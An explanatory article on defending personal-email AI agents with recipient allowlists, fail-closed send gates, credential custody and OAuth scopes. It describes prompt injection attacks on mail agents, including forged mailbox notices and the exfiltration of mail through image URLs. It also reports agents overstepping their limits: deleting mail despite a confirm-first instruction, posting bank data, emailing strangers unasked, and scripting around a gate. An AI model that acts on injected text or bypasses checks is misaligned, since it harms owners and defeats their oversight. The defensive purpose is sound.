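# Recipient allowlists and human approval for AI agents that send personal email

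## What can go wrong when an AI agent sends mail from a personal account?

An email agent is an AI model that reads the mail of a person (the owner) and calls tools, such as search or send functions, on the owner's behalf. It writes in the owner's name and from the owner's address, so a recipient usually cannot tell its messages from ones the owner typed. Consumer email agents spread quickly in 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots among the tools whose users hand over logins for email and social media.

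Two controls limit what such an agent can send. A recipient allowlist specifies the addresses, domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) or groups that the agent may write to without asking. With escalation, software stops any message to someone not on the list and passes it to a person, who decides whether to send it.

### How a mail agent reads, drafts and sends

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, divide a mail agent into three parts. A large language model interprets the owner's request and picks the next step, but has no direct access to the mailbox. A framework, which is ordinary software, assembles the text the model reads and turns the model's choice into a tool call to search messages, create a draft, send or delete. The mail service stores the messages and carries out the call.

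Suppose an owner, Ana, asks her agent to tell the dentist that she cannot come on Tuesday. The model calls the search tool, and the framework adds the dentist's last message to the model's input. The model then writes a reply and calls the send tool with an address, a subject and a body. Some agents send the email at once, while others stop at a draft and leave the owner to send it.

Wu and colleagues write $C_t$ for everything the model has in front of it at a given step *t*, its context. This has four parts: the developer's standing instructions ($P_{sys}$), the owner's request ($I_u$), the mail retrieved so far ($M_t$) and the available tools ($\Omega$). The model uses this context to select a mailbox operation or to answer in words instead. Anyone who knows Ana's address can add to $M_t$ by emailing her. The same request from Ana can therefore lead to different actions on different days,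 depending on what strangers have sent her.

### The recipient allowlist and its inbound counterpart

Ana's agent regularly writes to her sister, her dentist and her landlord, and her allowlist contains those three email addresses. When a pipe under her kitchen sink leaks, she complains to the landlord, who replies with the name and email address of a plumber she has never emailed. Ana tells the agent to arrange a visit.

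The send gate is code outside the model that checks every outgoing message against the list and allows, holds or refuses it. It allows a message to the sister, but holds the message to the plumber so that Ana sees it on her phone before it leaves her account. With a list but no escalation, the gate would have to drop the plumber message, and the pipe would go on leaking. Without a list or escalation, the agent could write to anybody. Telling the model to ask first is a weaker safeguard. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* describes how, in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted the emails of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, despite an instruction to confirm before acting.

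Some people call a recipient allowlist a "sender allowlist", because it applies on the sending side. That name is easily confused with an inbound list of people whose mail the agent will read, or whose requests it will obey. An inbound list limits the text that reaches the model, whereas a recipient allowlist limits where that text can go afterwards. The same person can belong on one list and not the other. For example, Ana may want her agent to write to the landlord freely without letting the landlord give it orders.

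An agent with a list of approved senders still needs a list of approved recipients. Ana's sister might forward a newsletter that contains hostile text, or a thief might take over the sister's account. In both cases, the hostile text would come from an address that Ana trusts. A sender list strict enough to block these messages would also block much of the mail the agent is meant to handle, including first messages from plumbers.

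A bad message can leave Ana's account for three reasons. An attacker may have planted text in her inbox that steers the agent. The agent may have mistaken the recipient or misread the request. Or it may have written and sent something she never asked for. The cause matters when designing the gate, because only an attacker will deliberately look for gaps in the policy.

### Attacks through the inbox

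Prompt injection is text in an email, file or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the owner's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words the model should obey. In Wu and colleagues' study, the attacker knows only the victim's email address and needs only to send an email that the agent later reads. The attacker does not steal a password, break into the mail server or tamper with the agent's software.

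The simplest injections tell the model to carry out a command. These work poorly against mail agents because the command conflicts with the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the model's training against harmful acts. Wu and colleagues built a less direct attack, in which emails imitate technical notices about the condition of the mailbox and present the operation the attacker wants as a repair needed before the owner's task can continue. This creates no open conflict between instructions, and carrying out the repair is a reasonable response to the false notice.

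Tests of the method covered six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4.6, and four frameworks for building agents. The attacks had four aims: to expose private mail, send phishing messages from the victim's account, give the owner false information, and tamper with the mailbox. There were five emails for each combination of model and aim, and each email was run on all four frameworks, for a total of 480 trials. Each rival method was also tested in 480 trials.

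| Method of attack | Trials in which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Four template attacks that state a command | 4.58% to 8.13% |
| GCG, which optimises strings of characters | 5.00% |
| Text that a model writes freely, given only the goal | 14.38% |
| The same, in the tone of a mail administrator | 22.50% |
| PAIR, which refines readable text by trial and error | 26.04% |
| TAP, a further method of that type | 33.13% |
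| Wu and colleagues' forged mailbox condition | 73.54% |

The attacks succeeded between 57.5% of the time on Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and 85% on DeepSeek-V3.2. The false condition mattered more than the plausible story around it. Removing only the condition lowered the average success rate to 23.13%, while removing only the story lowered it to 40.42%. Filtering the inbox would have helped little, since four widely downloaded spam and phishing classifiers flagged between 6 and 11 of 120 attack emails.

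Outside the controlled trials, Wu and colleagues tried the attack on 63 working email applications and hijacked all of them, with the first success taking fewer than two attempts on average. The applications came from GitHub and Hugging Face, sites where developers publish code and models, so the result applies less directly to the closed products of large companies. The percentages show that an agent's own judgement is a poor final safeguard, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary owner will receive such an email, because they come from particular models and from attacks that specialists prepared carefully. Of the 67 vendors the researchers informed, 22 formally acknowledged the risk.

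A recipient allowlist would stop only one of the four aims. To mail Ana's private correspondence to an attacker, the agent must write to an address that is not on her list, so the gate would block the message. Deleting her mail or giving her a false summary involves no outgoing message for the gate to check, and a phishing email to her sister would pass because her sister is on the list. Human confirmation had some effect in the trials, where the agent stopped to request confirmation or further authorisation in 12 of the 127 failed attacks. Wu and colleagues add that compulsory approval of every risky action would reduce the damage but also disrupt the automation that people want from an agent.

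### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an AI agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker reaches the model through the untrusted content, and the theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent that sends mail from a personal account has all three as soon as its owner connects it, because the inbox holds private messages and accepts text from strangers.

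Willison holds that the only reliable protection is to remove one of three things: the agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, or its ability to send data out. He considers the last generally the easiest to remove. An article in *The Economist* had proposed that AI engineers think like Victorian bridge builders, who allowed for unreliable iron with margins and redundancy. Willison agrees that AI is unreliable but rejects this remedy for security, because an attacker, unlike iron, searches for weak points. If an attack works one time in a hundred, an adversary will find that one time, so a filter that stops 99% of attacks still fails.

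In October 2025 Meta published a related guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send nothing, such as deleting Ana's mail. The trifecta doesn't cover deletion because it concerns theft.

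Ana's agent needs all three to do its job, because it has to read strangers' mail, know her affairs, and write to people. The recipient allowlist is a compromise on the last of these, since it lets the agent write freely to three people but requires approval for anyone else. Whether that satisfies Willison's condition depends on whether those three addresses are harmless destinations and whether the agent has any other way to send information out.

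Sending mail is only the most obvious way for information to leave the owner's accounts. In January 2026, Willison recorded an attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, hidden instructions in one message led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's Google Form. The data travelled inside the web address of an image that the program tried to load, and the program permitted images from the Google domain that also hosts the forms. The assistant sent no email, so a recipient allowlist would not have stopped the attack. Superhuman issued a fix.

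### Mistakes about the recipient or the request

An agent published Shane Mac's bank balances with no attacker involved. Mac, a start-up chief executive in Nashville, used two agents built on Grok Bot, a product of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. He had given one, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. In the autumn of 2026 an employee alerted him to a post in his name. It showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a building project at his home, and recurring charges including Netflix and car insurance, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, a story from the *Wall Street Journal*. Tangermann adds that the channel belonged to the company's executive team.

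According to Mac, the agent confused chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly." Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, also points to the agents' shared cloud computer as a cause. Mac believed he was keeping his personal and work lives separate, but the separation seems to have depended more on the agents' names than on what each agent could access. The finance agent's read-only access prevented it from moving money but not from repeating what it had read.

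The case concerns Slack, but much the same could happen with email. One of Mac's agents had a legitimate reason to post in the executive channel, so a single allowlist shared by both agents would have let the finance agent's post through, while a separate list for the finance agent, containing only Mac, would have blocked it. Similar names cause trouble in other products too. Mint also describes a mother in Austin who used Muse to organise a birthday party. The agent merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest, an error she noticed because she checked the guest list.

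### How often people misaddress email

People make these mistakes too, so agents' error rates should be compared with a human rate. The best source for a human rate is OVIC's *Case Study* (2026), from the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria. It covers a large government organisation that sends over 1.2 million emails a year. In the 2024–25 financial year, the organisation reported 32 emails sent to a wrong address or recipient, or about one in 37,500, and another 13 with the wrong attachment.

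That rate is a minimum, because much misaddressed mail goes unnoticed, or the recipient deletes it and nobody tells a regulator. At the same rate, a person who sends ten emails a day would misaddress one about every ten years, which few people who use address autocomplete would find plausible. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns in *Incidents reported to us and what you can do to stay secure* (2024) that its own data cover only incidents that someone discovered and then reported.

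Sending to the wrong recipient is a leading cause of reported incidents almost everywhere. The ICO's *Incident types* has a category for emails containing personal data that go to the wrong address. Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025) puts this category at 21% of all incidents reported to the ICO between October and December 2024, more than any other type. Reports have since reached a record, with 4,604 incidents of all kinds in July to September 2026, according to Martin's *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (2026). If the share from late 2024 still held, about 970 of those would be misaddressed emails, though the mix may well have shifted as cyberattacks increased.

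Other regulators' figures look higher, partly because they count different things. Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's notifiable data breaches statistic dashboard* shows that email to the wrong recipient made up 44% of Australian breaches in the first half of 2025, counting only those caused by human error. The Irish regulator received 6,521 valid notifications in 2025, and Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* attributes almost half to correspondence sent to the wrong recipient, including letters.

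The causes the Victorian organisation found are more useful to Ana than the rates. Employees had several case files open and pasted from the wrong one. They accepted addresses that autocomplete suggested, or took them from a personal address book instead of the central database, which was itself sometimes out of date. An agent can go wrong in each of these ways, and Mac's case resembles the one with too many open files. Autocomplete also tends to suggest people the sender has written to before, so many wrong recipients are familiar ones that a generous allowlist would include.

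None of this shows whether agents misaddress mail more or less often than people do. Mac's case is a single event, with no count of the messages that were sent correctly. One user of an agent from the start-up Instinct told Mint that the agent works perfectly 90% of the time, but that figure is an impression and covers shopping and taxis as well as messages.

### Messages nobody asked for

An agent can also send an accurate email to the right address when its owner didn't want any email sent. In December 2025, the agents of the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models pursue open-ended goals, emailed strangers. The agents were pursuing a broad goal they had been given, but no person had decided that they should contact these people.

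According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted in a company forum. The agent posted a reply to the forum without authorisation, and another employee followed its advice. For nearly two hours, employees without the right permissions could access sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no one had misused user data. The forum was an ordinary place for a reply, so a check on the destination alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

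The most alarming example for a personal mailbox is an unconfirmed claim from September 2026. A Reddit user said that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's linked Gmail account without permission or warning. *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, in Hindustan Times, relies on screenshots that circulated on X. The newspaper could not verify them, and the original post has disappeared from Reddit. The screenshots show chatbot messages describing how it looked up FBI contacts in the mailbox, sent the email and received a confirmation from Gmail. Even if the screenshots are genuine, these messages are weak evidence, because a model can produce a fluent account of things it never did. A copy of the email in the account's sent folder would be stronger evidence.

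If Ana's agent had tried to email the FBI, her allowlist would have held the message, because it includes only her sister, her dentist and her landlord. It would also hold the message to the plumber, which she does want sent. The address alone doesn't show whether a message is an errand, an attack, a mistake or something she never requested, so Ana has to decide on each message to a recipient who isn't on the list. But if the agent complained to her landlord about the leak without being asked, the message would be sent without her approval because the landlord is on the list.

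## Where must the recipient check sit so that the agent cannot send around it?

Ana can decide about the plumber's message only if it reaches the send gate. If the agent has another way into the mailbox, it can bypass the gate. The recipient check can run in four places: the model's instructions, the agent program (the framework around the model), a separate service that holds the mailbox credentials, or the mail provider.

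| Place of the rule | What defeats it | Who can set it up |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Hostile text in an email, a misreading, or loss of the instruction from the context | Any owner, in one sentence |
| The agent program | A script, browser or second program that uses the same login; a changed setting | The program's developer; the owner, where the program has a setting for it |
| A separate service that holds the credentials | Another copy of the credentials, or a browser signed in to the mailbox | An organisation, a vendor, or an owner able to run a server |
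| The mail provider | A route or kind of account that the provider's rule does not cover | The provider, and the administrator of an organisation's accounts |

### Why an instruction is not a gate

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* draws on Summer Yue's posts to explain how her OpenClaw agent deleted her mail in February 2026. Yue asked the agent to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the session filled the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The software then compacted the context, replacing earlier text with a shorter version so the session could continue. The shorter version left out Yue's instruction, and the agent deleted hundreds of emails. She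 could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed every process.

Nothing in the software enforced "confirm before acting". In Wu and colleagues' notation, it was part of $I_u$, the owner's request, and could affect the model only while the context $C_t$ contained it. Yue's explanation is that compaction removed the instruction, leaving the model no sign that it had ever existed. She was not certain, because she thought she might have missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she deleted those she could find in the agent's files. Under either explanation, only written instructions restrained the model from calling the delete function.

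The agent later apologised and wrote the rule into its memory as a hard rule. That memory is also text the model reads, so it can fail in the same way. A delete function that could not run without confirmation from Yue's phone would have worked whatever was in the model's context.

An agent can still follow an attacker's text over an instruction that remains in its context, as happened in most of Wu and colleagues' trials. Google accepts in *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* that system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) cannot solve prompt injection alone, and it adds fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses its Gemini agent can open. Telling an agent to ask before sending is still worthwhile, because it reduces the number of bad messages that reach the check.

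### A check inside the agent program

A developer can put the check in the framework, between the model's choice and the tool call, where compaction cannot remove it.

Anthropic's Claude has this kind of check in its Gmail connector, which can draft, send and forward mail for paying users. According to TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, the connector asks for approval by default. The owner can turn this off, but on Team and Enterprise plans an administrator decides whether members may do so. This is the easiest protection for someone like Ana to get, since it requires no server or technical skill.

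Its weakness is that the agent program usually holds the mailbox login as well. Suppose Ana's agent can run code, and the login sits in a file on the same computer. The gate holds the message to the plumber. To finish the errand, the model writes a few lines of code that read the file and call Gmail directly. This can happen without an attacker. Google warns that an agent working through a long problem may attempt an unsafe shortcut, and its Policy Guardian inspects commands, scripts and outbound requests before they run. But such an inspector has to recognise every script that could send mail, so it is simpler to keep logins where the agent's scripts can't find them.

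### Who holds the mailbox credentials

When Ana connects an agent to Gmail, Google asks for her consent and then issues an access token, a string of characters that a program attaches to each request. The token carries the permissions she granted, called scopes in OAuth, the standard for this exchange. Gmail checks that the token is valid and covers the requested action. These checks do not distinguish a carefully written program from a script that a model just wrote.

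Credential custody means that the gate keeps the mailbox token and the agent never sees it. The agent gets a different key, which only the gate accepts. The agent passes each message to the gate, which checks the recipients, attaches the mailbox token and forwards the message to Gmail. If the agent writes its own script to contact Gmail directly, Gmail will reject the request because the script doesn't have the token.

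SecureAuth's *Google Workspace* describes a commercial service that sits between agents and Google's tools. An organisation sets a policy rule for each tool, so that some agents can message, schedule or edit while others only read, and the service records every call. A programmer could build a smaller version for a single mailbox. Most owners would have to rely on a vendor, which would hold a token giving access to all their email and become a target for thieves.

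Keeping the credentials in the gate doesn't help if the agent can use another copy. Ana may have connected the agent directly before she installed the gate, and that old token works until she revokes it. If the gate runs on the agent's computer under the same user account, the agent can read the files that hold the gate's token. The gate should run on another machine, or under an account whose files the agent can't access. The allowlist should be kept there too, since an agent that can edit the list can approve its own recipients. Ana can check the setup by switching the gate off and asking the agent to email her at a second address. If the email arrives, the agent can send without the gate.

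### What the mailbox permissions allow

A token's permissions determine how much damage someone can do with a leaked copy. Google publishes the full list of permissions for Gmail. Microsoft lists them on a separate page for each operation in Graph, the interface programs use to reach Outlook mailboxes.

| Permission | Creates drafts | Sends mail |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.readonly | No | No |
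| Gmail: gmail.compose | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail: gmail.send | No | Yes |
| Gmail: gmail.modify | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail: full mailbox access | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | No |
| Microsoft: Mail.Send | No | Yes |

Every Gmail permission that lets an agent write drafts also lets it send email. For example, Google describes the gmail.compose permission as "Manage drafts and send emails", and *Method*, its reference page for sending a draft, lists gmail.compose among the permissions that are each enough to send an existing draft to everyone in the To, Cc and Bcc fields.

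Microsoft separates permission to draft email from permission to send it. According to Microsoft, a program needs Mail.ReadWrite to create a draft and Mail.Send to send it. Microsoft's *message send* requires Mail.Send for personal accounts too. The entry for *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, a related permission for shared mailboxes, includes the sentence "Does not include permission to send mail."

An Outlook owner can therefore give the agent Mail.ReadWrite and reserve Mail.Send for the gate, and Microsoft will reject any send the agent attempts. The agent could still delete mail, as Yue's agent did. On Gmail, the agent should get no more than gmail.readonly, so the gate has to create the drafts as well as send them.

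In its setup guide, Google tells developers who connect an agent to its Gmail server to request the gmail.readonly and gmail.compose permissions. In the guide's example, the agent creates a draft, which the user then reviews and sends from Gmail. The agent's tool can only create the draft, but gmail.compose also permits sending, so a program that used the same token with Gmail's ordinary API could send the draft itself.

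No permission on Google's list limits the recipients, and neither does Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite or Mail.Send. A program with gmail.send can write to Ana's sister or anyone else. Google lets an organisation's administrators mark a Workspace agent as trusted, blocked or limited to specific data, but these levels also select services and scopes rather than recipients. Ana cannot get a token that works for only three addresses, so the allowlist has to be in code between the agent and the token.

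### Google's November 2026 rules for Workspace

A provider can put a check where every program must pass it, no matter who wrote the program. On 24 November 2026 Google announced such checks for Workspace, its suite of mail and office tools for organisations, in *Built for trust and control: New AI agent protections and developer tools in Google Workspace*. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* quotes two Google executives, Chandu Thota and Brad Calder: "Policy checks, data boundaries, and human confirmation have to live in the request path." According to the announcement, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Google had built its older interfaces "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent." With an agent, a valid token shows that the owner once connected it, but gives little evidence of whether the owner wants a particular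 email sent.

Google now offers agents two routes into Workspace. One is a set of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. The other is a command-line program for agents that run on a local computer. The servers began rolling out on 1 May, according to Google's *agent tools and security updates for workspace developers* (2026). Both routes are now open to all Workspace customers and developers, and the new controls are due within about two weeks of the announcement.

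#### Confirmation and administrators' rules

Help Net Security reports that both routes enforce the user's confirmation before an agent sends email, changes who can open a file in Google Drive, or makes bulk edits. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) describes a narrower check, which follows policies set by an organisation's administrator. For mail, it applies to messages to people outside the organisation, while drafting stays automatic. Gerke, in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, also describes confirmation as something administrators can require. An organisation would be unwise to assume that the check is on until an administrator has verified the setting.

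When an agent calls a sensitive tool, Google's server returns a form that asks for confirmation, even if the call comes from a service account (a login for software) that acts for a user. In MCP, the agent program receives this kind of form, displays it and sends back the answer. The check therefore relies on the agent program, which could bypass it by filling in the form itself.

Google's Workspace Studio, a tool for building automated workflows, handles this better. Since August, Google (2026) has let administrators require confirmation for steps that share data externally. Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, explains that the confirmation request appears on an approvals page inside Google's product, and the workflow plays no part in delivering the answer. Each workflow also has its own login with a small subset of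 the owner's permissions, so one that sends mail cannot open files in Drive. Administrators can add rules that block an action or require confirmation, depending on the data involved.

#### Agent identities and the required route

Under the November rules, an outside agent needs its own OAuth client ID, the identity a program uses to ask Google for access. The developer marks that identity as belonging to an AI agent, and the MCP servers reject user-authorised clients without the mark. Administrators can then distinguish agents from ordinary applications, see a log of what each agent did and what users approved, and withdraw an agent's access. Google says that withdrawing an OAuth grant ends access immediately, which would have let Yue stop her agent without running to the computer. Google plans to let users view the log and withdraw access themselves, and also block outside agents from particular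 emails and files.

From 1 February 2027 agents must use the MCP servers or the command-line program, while conventional applications can keep using the older REST interface, through which programs call Gmail directly. However, Gerke reports that Google will hold agents that keep using REST to the quotas of its free Standard tier, as does Playtech's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive*. For the MCP servers, that tier allows 5,000 requests a day for each product and project. If the REST quota is similar, a vendor with thousands of customers would soon exhaust it, but a program that handles one person's mail would not. The rule also relies on developers to declare that their program is an agent.

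The accompanying terms forbid AI tool providers from training models on Workspace data or storing the raw data permanently. An organisation's existing data loss prevention rules, which look for sensitive content, will apply to agents' actions. Google will start charging for the higher-volume tier on 1 April 2027.

None of this gives Ana a list of three addresses. Her personal account has no administrator to write a policy, and no organisation that would count her sister as internal and the plumber as external. Even in a company, a rule about external mail differs from an allowlist because it would hold a routine note to an old client and let through a confidential one to the wrong colleague. Shane Mac's bank balances, for instance, never left his company. Google has begun to address internal sharing in Studio workflows with an administrators' setting called "Collaboration steps", which Releasebot's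 *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* lists among the changes of November 2026.

### Other actions that send mail

Several ordinary actions make an email provider send or forward mail without the agent calling the send function. The recipient check has to cover each of these actions, or the owner has to withhold the access that allows it.

| Action | How information leaves | How to close the route |
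|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | The calendar service emails the event's title and description to every guest | Give read-only calendar access, or have the gate check guests as recipients |
| File sharing | The file service emails a notice and opens the file to its recipient | Have the gate check each new reader as a recipient, and refuse links that anyone can open |
| Forwarding rule | A filter passes on later mail with no further action by the agent | Withhold access to mail settings, so that only the owner can create rules |
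| Scheduled send | The message leaves after the check, when its text or the allowlist may have changed | Keep the message and its timer inside the gate, and check again at release |
| Webmail in a browser | The agent presses the send button on a page where the owner is signed in | Give the agent a browser with no mailbox login, and block webmail sites |
| SMTP, the older protocol for sending mail | A program connects to the mail server without using the provider's newer interface | Never give the agent full mailbox access or the mailbox password |

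An event description can contain as much private text as an email, so when a gate that checks guests holds an invitation for approval, it should show Ana the description too. Google's setup guide lists only read-only permissions for its calendar server, and an agent with only those cannot invite anyone. Other installations grant broader permissions. SecureAuth warns that an agent connected to Workspace can delete calendar events, so an owner should check the permissions on the token itself.

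A forwarding rule can do more harm than a single email because it keeps working after the session ends. On Gmail, a program with the gmail.settings.basic permission can create filters that forward mail. Google reserves the more sensitive gmail.settings.sharing permission for organisations' administrators. Gmail also asks the holder of a new forwarding address to confirm it, which catches a mistyped address but doesn't stop an attacker who controls that inbox.

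Studio's "Wait until" step can pause a workflow for up to 14 days. If Ana removes a contact from her list during the pause, a workflow that checks the list only at the start would still send the message.

An agent can send over SMTP only if its token has full mailbox access, Gmail's broadest permission. Google's *Restricted Scopes* specifies that this access includes SMTP. A recipient check that inspects only Gmail API calls would miss any message sent that way.

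The browser is the hardest route to close. If the owner gives the agent a mailbox login, as some users of Muse and Dots do, it can send email from the webmail page, and its actions look like the owner's to the provider. This route uses no OAuth token that a service could withhold, and Google's confirmations for the MCP and command-line routes do not cover web pages. An owner who wants an enforceable recipient list must therefore give up the convenience of an agent signed in to webmail. The agent can still browse the rest of the web from a profile with no mailbox session, and submit email to the gate for sending.

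### A gate that fails closed

The gate's code can be short once only the gate can send email. The version below assumes that the agent submits a draft and cannot access the mailbox token, the allowlist or the log. Failing closed means sending nothing when a check produces an error or is inconclusive.

```
function request_send(agent, draft):
    message    = none
    recipients = []
    decision   = REFUSE
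    reason     = "check failed"

    try:
        message    = frozen_copy(draft)
        recipients = message.to + message.cc + message.bcc
        allowed    = load_allowlist(agent)

        if recipients is empty:
            reason = "no recipient"
        else if every address in recipients matches allowed:
            decision = ALLOW
            reason   = "all recipients listed"
        else:
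            decision = HOLD
            reason   = "recipient not listed"
    on error:
        decision = REFUSE
        reason   = "check failed"

    logged = write_log(time_now, agent, recipients,
                       fingerprint(message), decision, reason)
    if not logged:
        return REFUSE

    if decision == ALLOW:
        mail_service.send(message, mailbox_token)
    if decision == HOLD:
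        hold_for_owner(message)
    return decision
```

The function refuses to send a message unless every earlier step succeeds. It therefore refuses if the allowlist file is missing or an address is malformed. An email to Ana's sister with a stranger in the Bcc field is held for Ana, because one unlisted address holds the whole message. However, a broken list also stops harmless mail, such as a message to the dentist, until someone repairs it.

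The frozen copy prevents a switch between the check and the send. If the gate approved a draft and then had the provider send "draft 17", an agent with drafting permission could change the recipient in between. Gmail and Microsoft Graph both offer a call that sends a stored draft, but a call that takes the whole message in the request, as one of Microsoft's does, is safer because the gate then sends exactly the text and addresses it checked.

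The gate writes its log entry before it sends, so no message can leave without a record. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the message, which lets Ana match an entry to an email in her sent folder without storing a second copy of the email. A working version would add another entry after the provider replies. If the connection drops before that reply arrives, the email may or may not have been sent, so the gate should check the sent folder before it tries again. Otherwise, the landlord may receive the same complaint twice.

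## Who belongs on the list, and how is an address matched against it?

The send gate lets a message through only if every recipient matches the allowlist. How well this protects Ana depends on what kinds of entries she puts on the list and how the code compares addresses with them.

### Kinds of entry

An entry can be an exact address, a domain, a group, a saved contact or a participant in the current thread. With most of these, someone else can change who the entry covers after Ana approves it.

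| Entry | Whom it covers | Who can change that without asking Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Exact address | The holder of one mailbox | Anyone who takes over the mailbox |
| Domain | Everyone with an address there | Whoever issues addresses at the domain |
| Group | Its current members | Whoever manages the membership |
| Saved contact | Whoever has the address on the contact card | Any person or program able to edit her contacts |
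| Thread participant | The people on the message the agent is answering | The sender of that message |

Nylas, a company that sells developers an interface for reading and sending email, recommends domain entries as the default. It reasons that most working agents need to reach only one or two domains, usually their own company's and a customer's. A company decides who gets an address at its domain, so the entry doesn't need editing when employees join or leave. But it still lets through a message to the wrong person at the right company.

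Anyone can get an address from a public provider such as Gmail. If Ana listed gmail.com to cover her sister, an attacker could open a Gmail account in a few minutes and become a permitted recipient. Nylas also suggests human approval for first contact with a new domain when an agent writes to many strangers, but this has the same problem. Once Ana had approved one person at Gmail, first contact with anyone else there would not require approval. A gate for personal mail should therefore reject public providers as domain entries and require each address there to be listed separately.

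Some products let an organisation combine entries for whole domains with entries for single addresses. Sluice's *Recipient Rules* describes a filter for agents' outgoing mail that allows only listed domains and blocks particular addresses within them. In its example, an agent may write to anyone at a customer's company except the chief executive. The filter has separate lists for the To, Cc and Bcc fields. It can also flag a message with too many recipients or forbid Bcc altogether. A ban on Bcc would inconvenience Ana little, since her agent's errands rarely need a hidden recipient.

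A group can be a mailing list or a label in Ana's address book. For a label such as "family", the gate can look up the members and check each one. A mailing list, such as one for the tenants in her building, has a single address, and an outside server forwards each message to members Ana may not know. The gate can check only the list's address, so approving it also approves everyone who joins later.

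The problem with labels is that few people maintain them. *Suggesting Friends Using the Implicit Social Graph* (Roth, Ben-David and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey in which only 16% of European mobile phone users had created contact groups. Users told the paper's Google researchers that making groups was tedious. Exact addresses are safer and less work for someone with a handful of regular correspondents.

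### Matching step by step

The gate first collects every address the message will go to. The To and Cc lines are text inside the message, but a mail server delivers to a separate list of addresses, the envelope, which the sending program supplies over SMTP. Bcc works because the hidden address is in the envelope but not in the text that other recipients get. The envelope can also contain an address that appears in no header, so a gate that sends over SMTP must check the envelope too. Gmail's ordinary interface takes the recipients from the To, Cc and Bcc fields, so checking those fields is enough there.

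Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) covers all four places. The example recipient limit in OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* mentions only the `to:` field of an email tool, so an administrator who copied it would need to add the same limit for any Cc and Bcc fields.

Next, the gate should discard the display name and compare only the address inside the angle brackets with the list. In `Peter Holm <thief@evil.example>`, the name is free text that the sender can set to anything, including the landlord's real address. A check that searched the whole line for a listed address could approve a message to the thief.

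Nylas' sample code then removes surrounding spaces, converts the address to lower case and takes everything after the last @ as the domain. The last @ is the right one because the part before it may legally contain another @ inside quotation marks. The code must split the field into single addresses before this step. Otherwise, given `thief@evil.example, desk@brightsmile.example`, it would find the dentist's domain and miss the thief's.

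Plus-tags need more care than capital letters. Gmail and many other providers deliver mail for `marta+photos@` to the mailbox `marta@`, but other servers treat the plus sign as an ordinary character, so the tagged address could belong to someone else. A gate that ignores tags everywhere could therefore let mail go to the wrong person. That is a worse mistake than sometimes holding a harmless message, which will happen if the gate never ignores tags.

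Lookalike characters are a risk mainly when Ana adds or approves an address by eye. The gate's exact comparison can tell the Cyrillic letter "а" from the Latin "a" because they have different character codes. To help Ana notice the difference, the gate can show a domain with non-Latin letters in its encoded form, which begins with `xn--`. This doesn't expose lookalikes made of plain Latin letters, such as "rn" in place of "m", so the gate could also display the most similar address on the list next to the new one.

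The gate then replaces nicknames and group labels with the addresses they stand for and compares each address with the list. It allows the message only if there is at least one recipient and the list covers every recipient's address.

A developer can easily write a weaker test by accident. Nylas defines the `is_not` condition in its outbound rules as matching only when no recipient has the given value. A rule that blocks a message when the recipient's domain `is_not` yourcompany.com therefore blocks it only when every recipient is outside the company ($R \cap A = \varnothing$), so an email to one colleague and one stranger goes to both. Nylas' sample code avoids this by checking each address and rejecting the whole message if any address fails.

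When one address fails the check, rejecting or holding the whole message is better than removing that address and sending the rest. If Ana's agent emailed the landlord and the plumber to arrange a visit, and the gate silently removed the plumber's address, the landlord would wait at home for a plumber who never received the email.

The gate also has to check the Reply-To header, which sets the default address for replies. An email to the dentist could pass every test above and still have an attacker's address in Reply-To. The dentist's reply, with Ana's appointment or medical details, would go to the attacker. The gate can treat Reply-To as one more recipient or remove the header, because replies to Ana's mail should normally come back to Ana.

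### Four addresses

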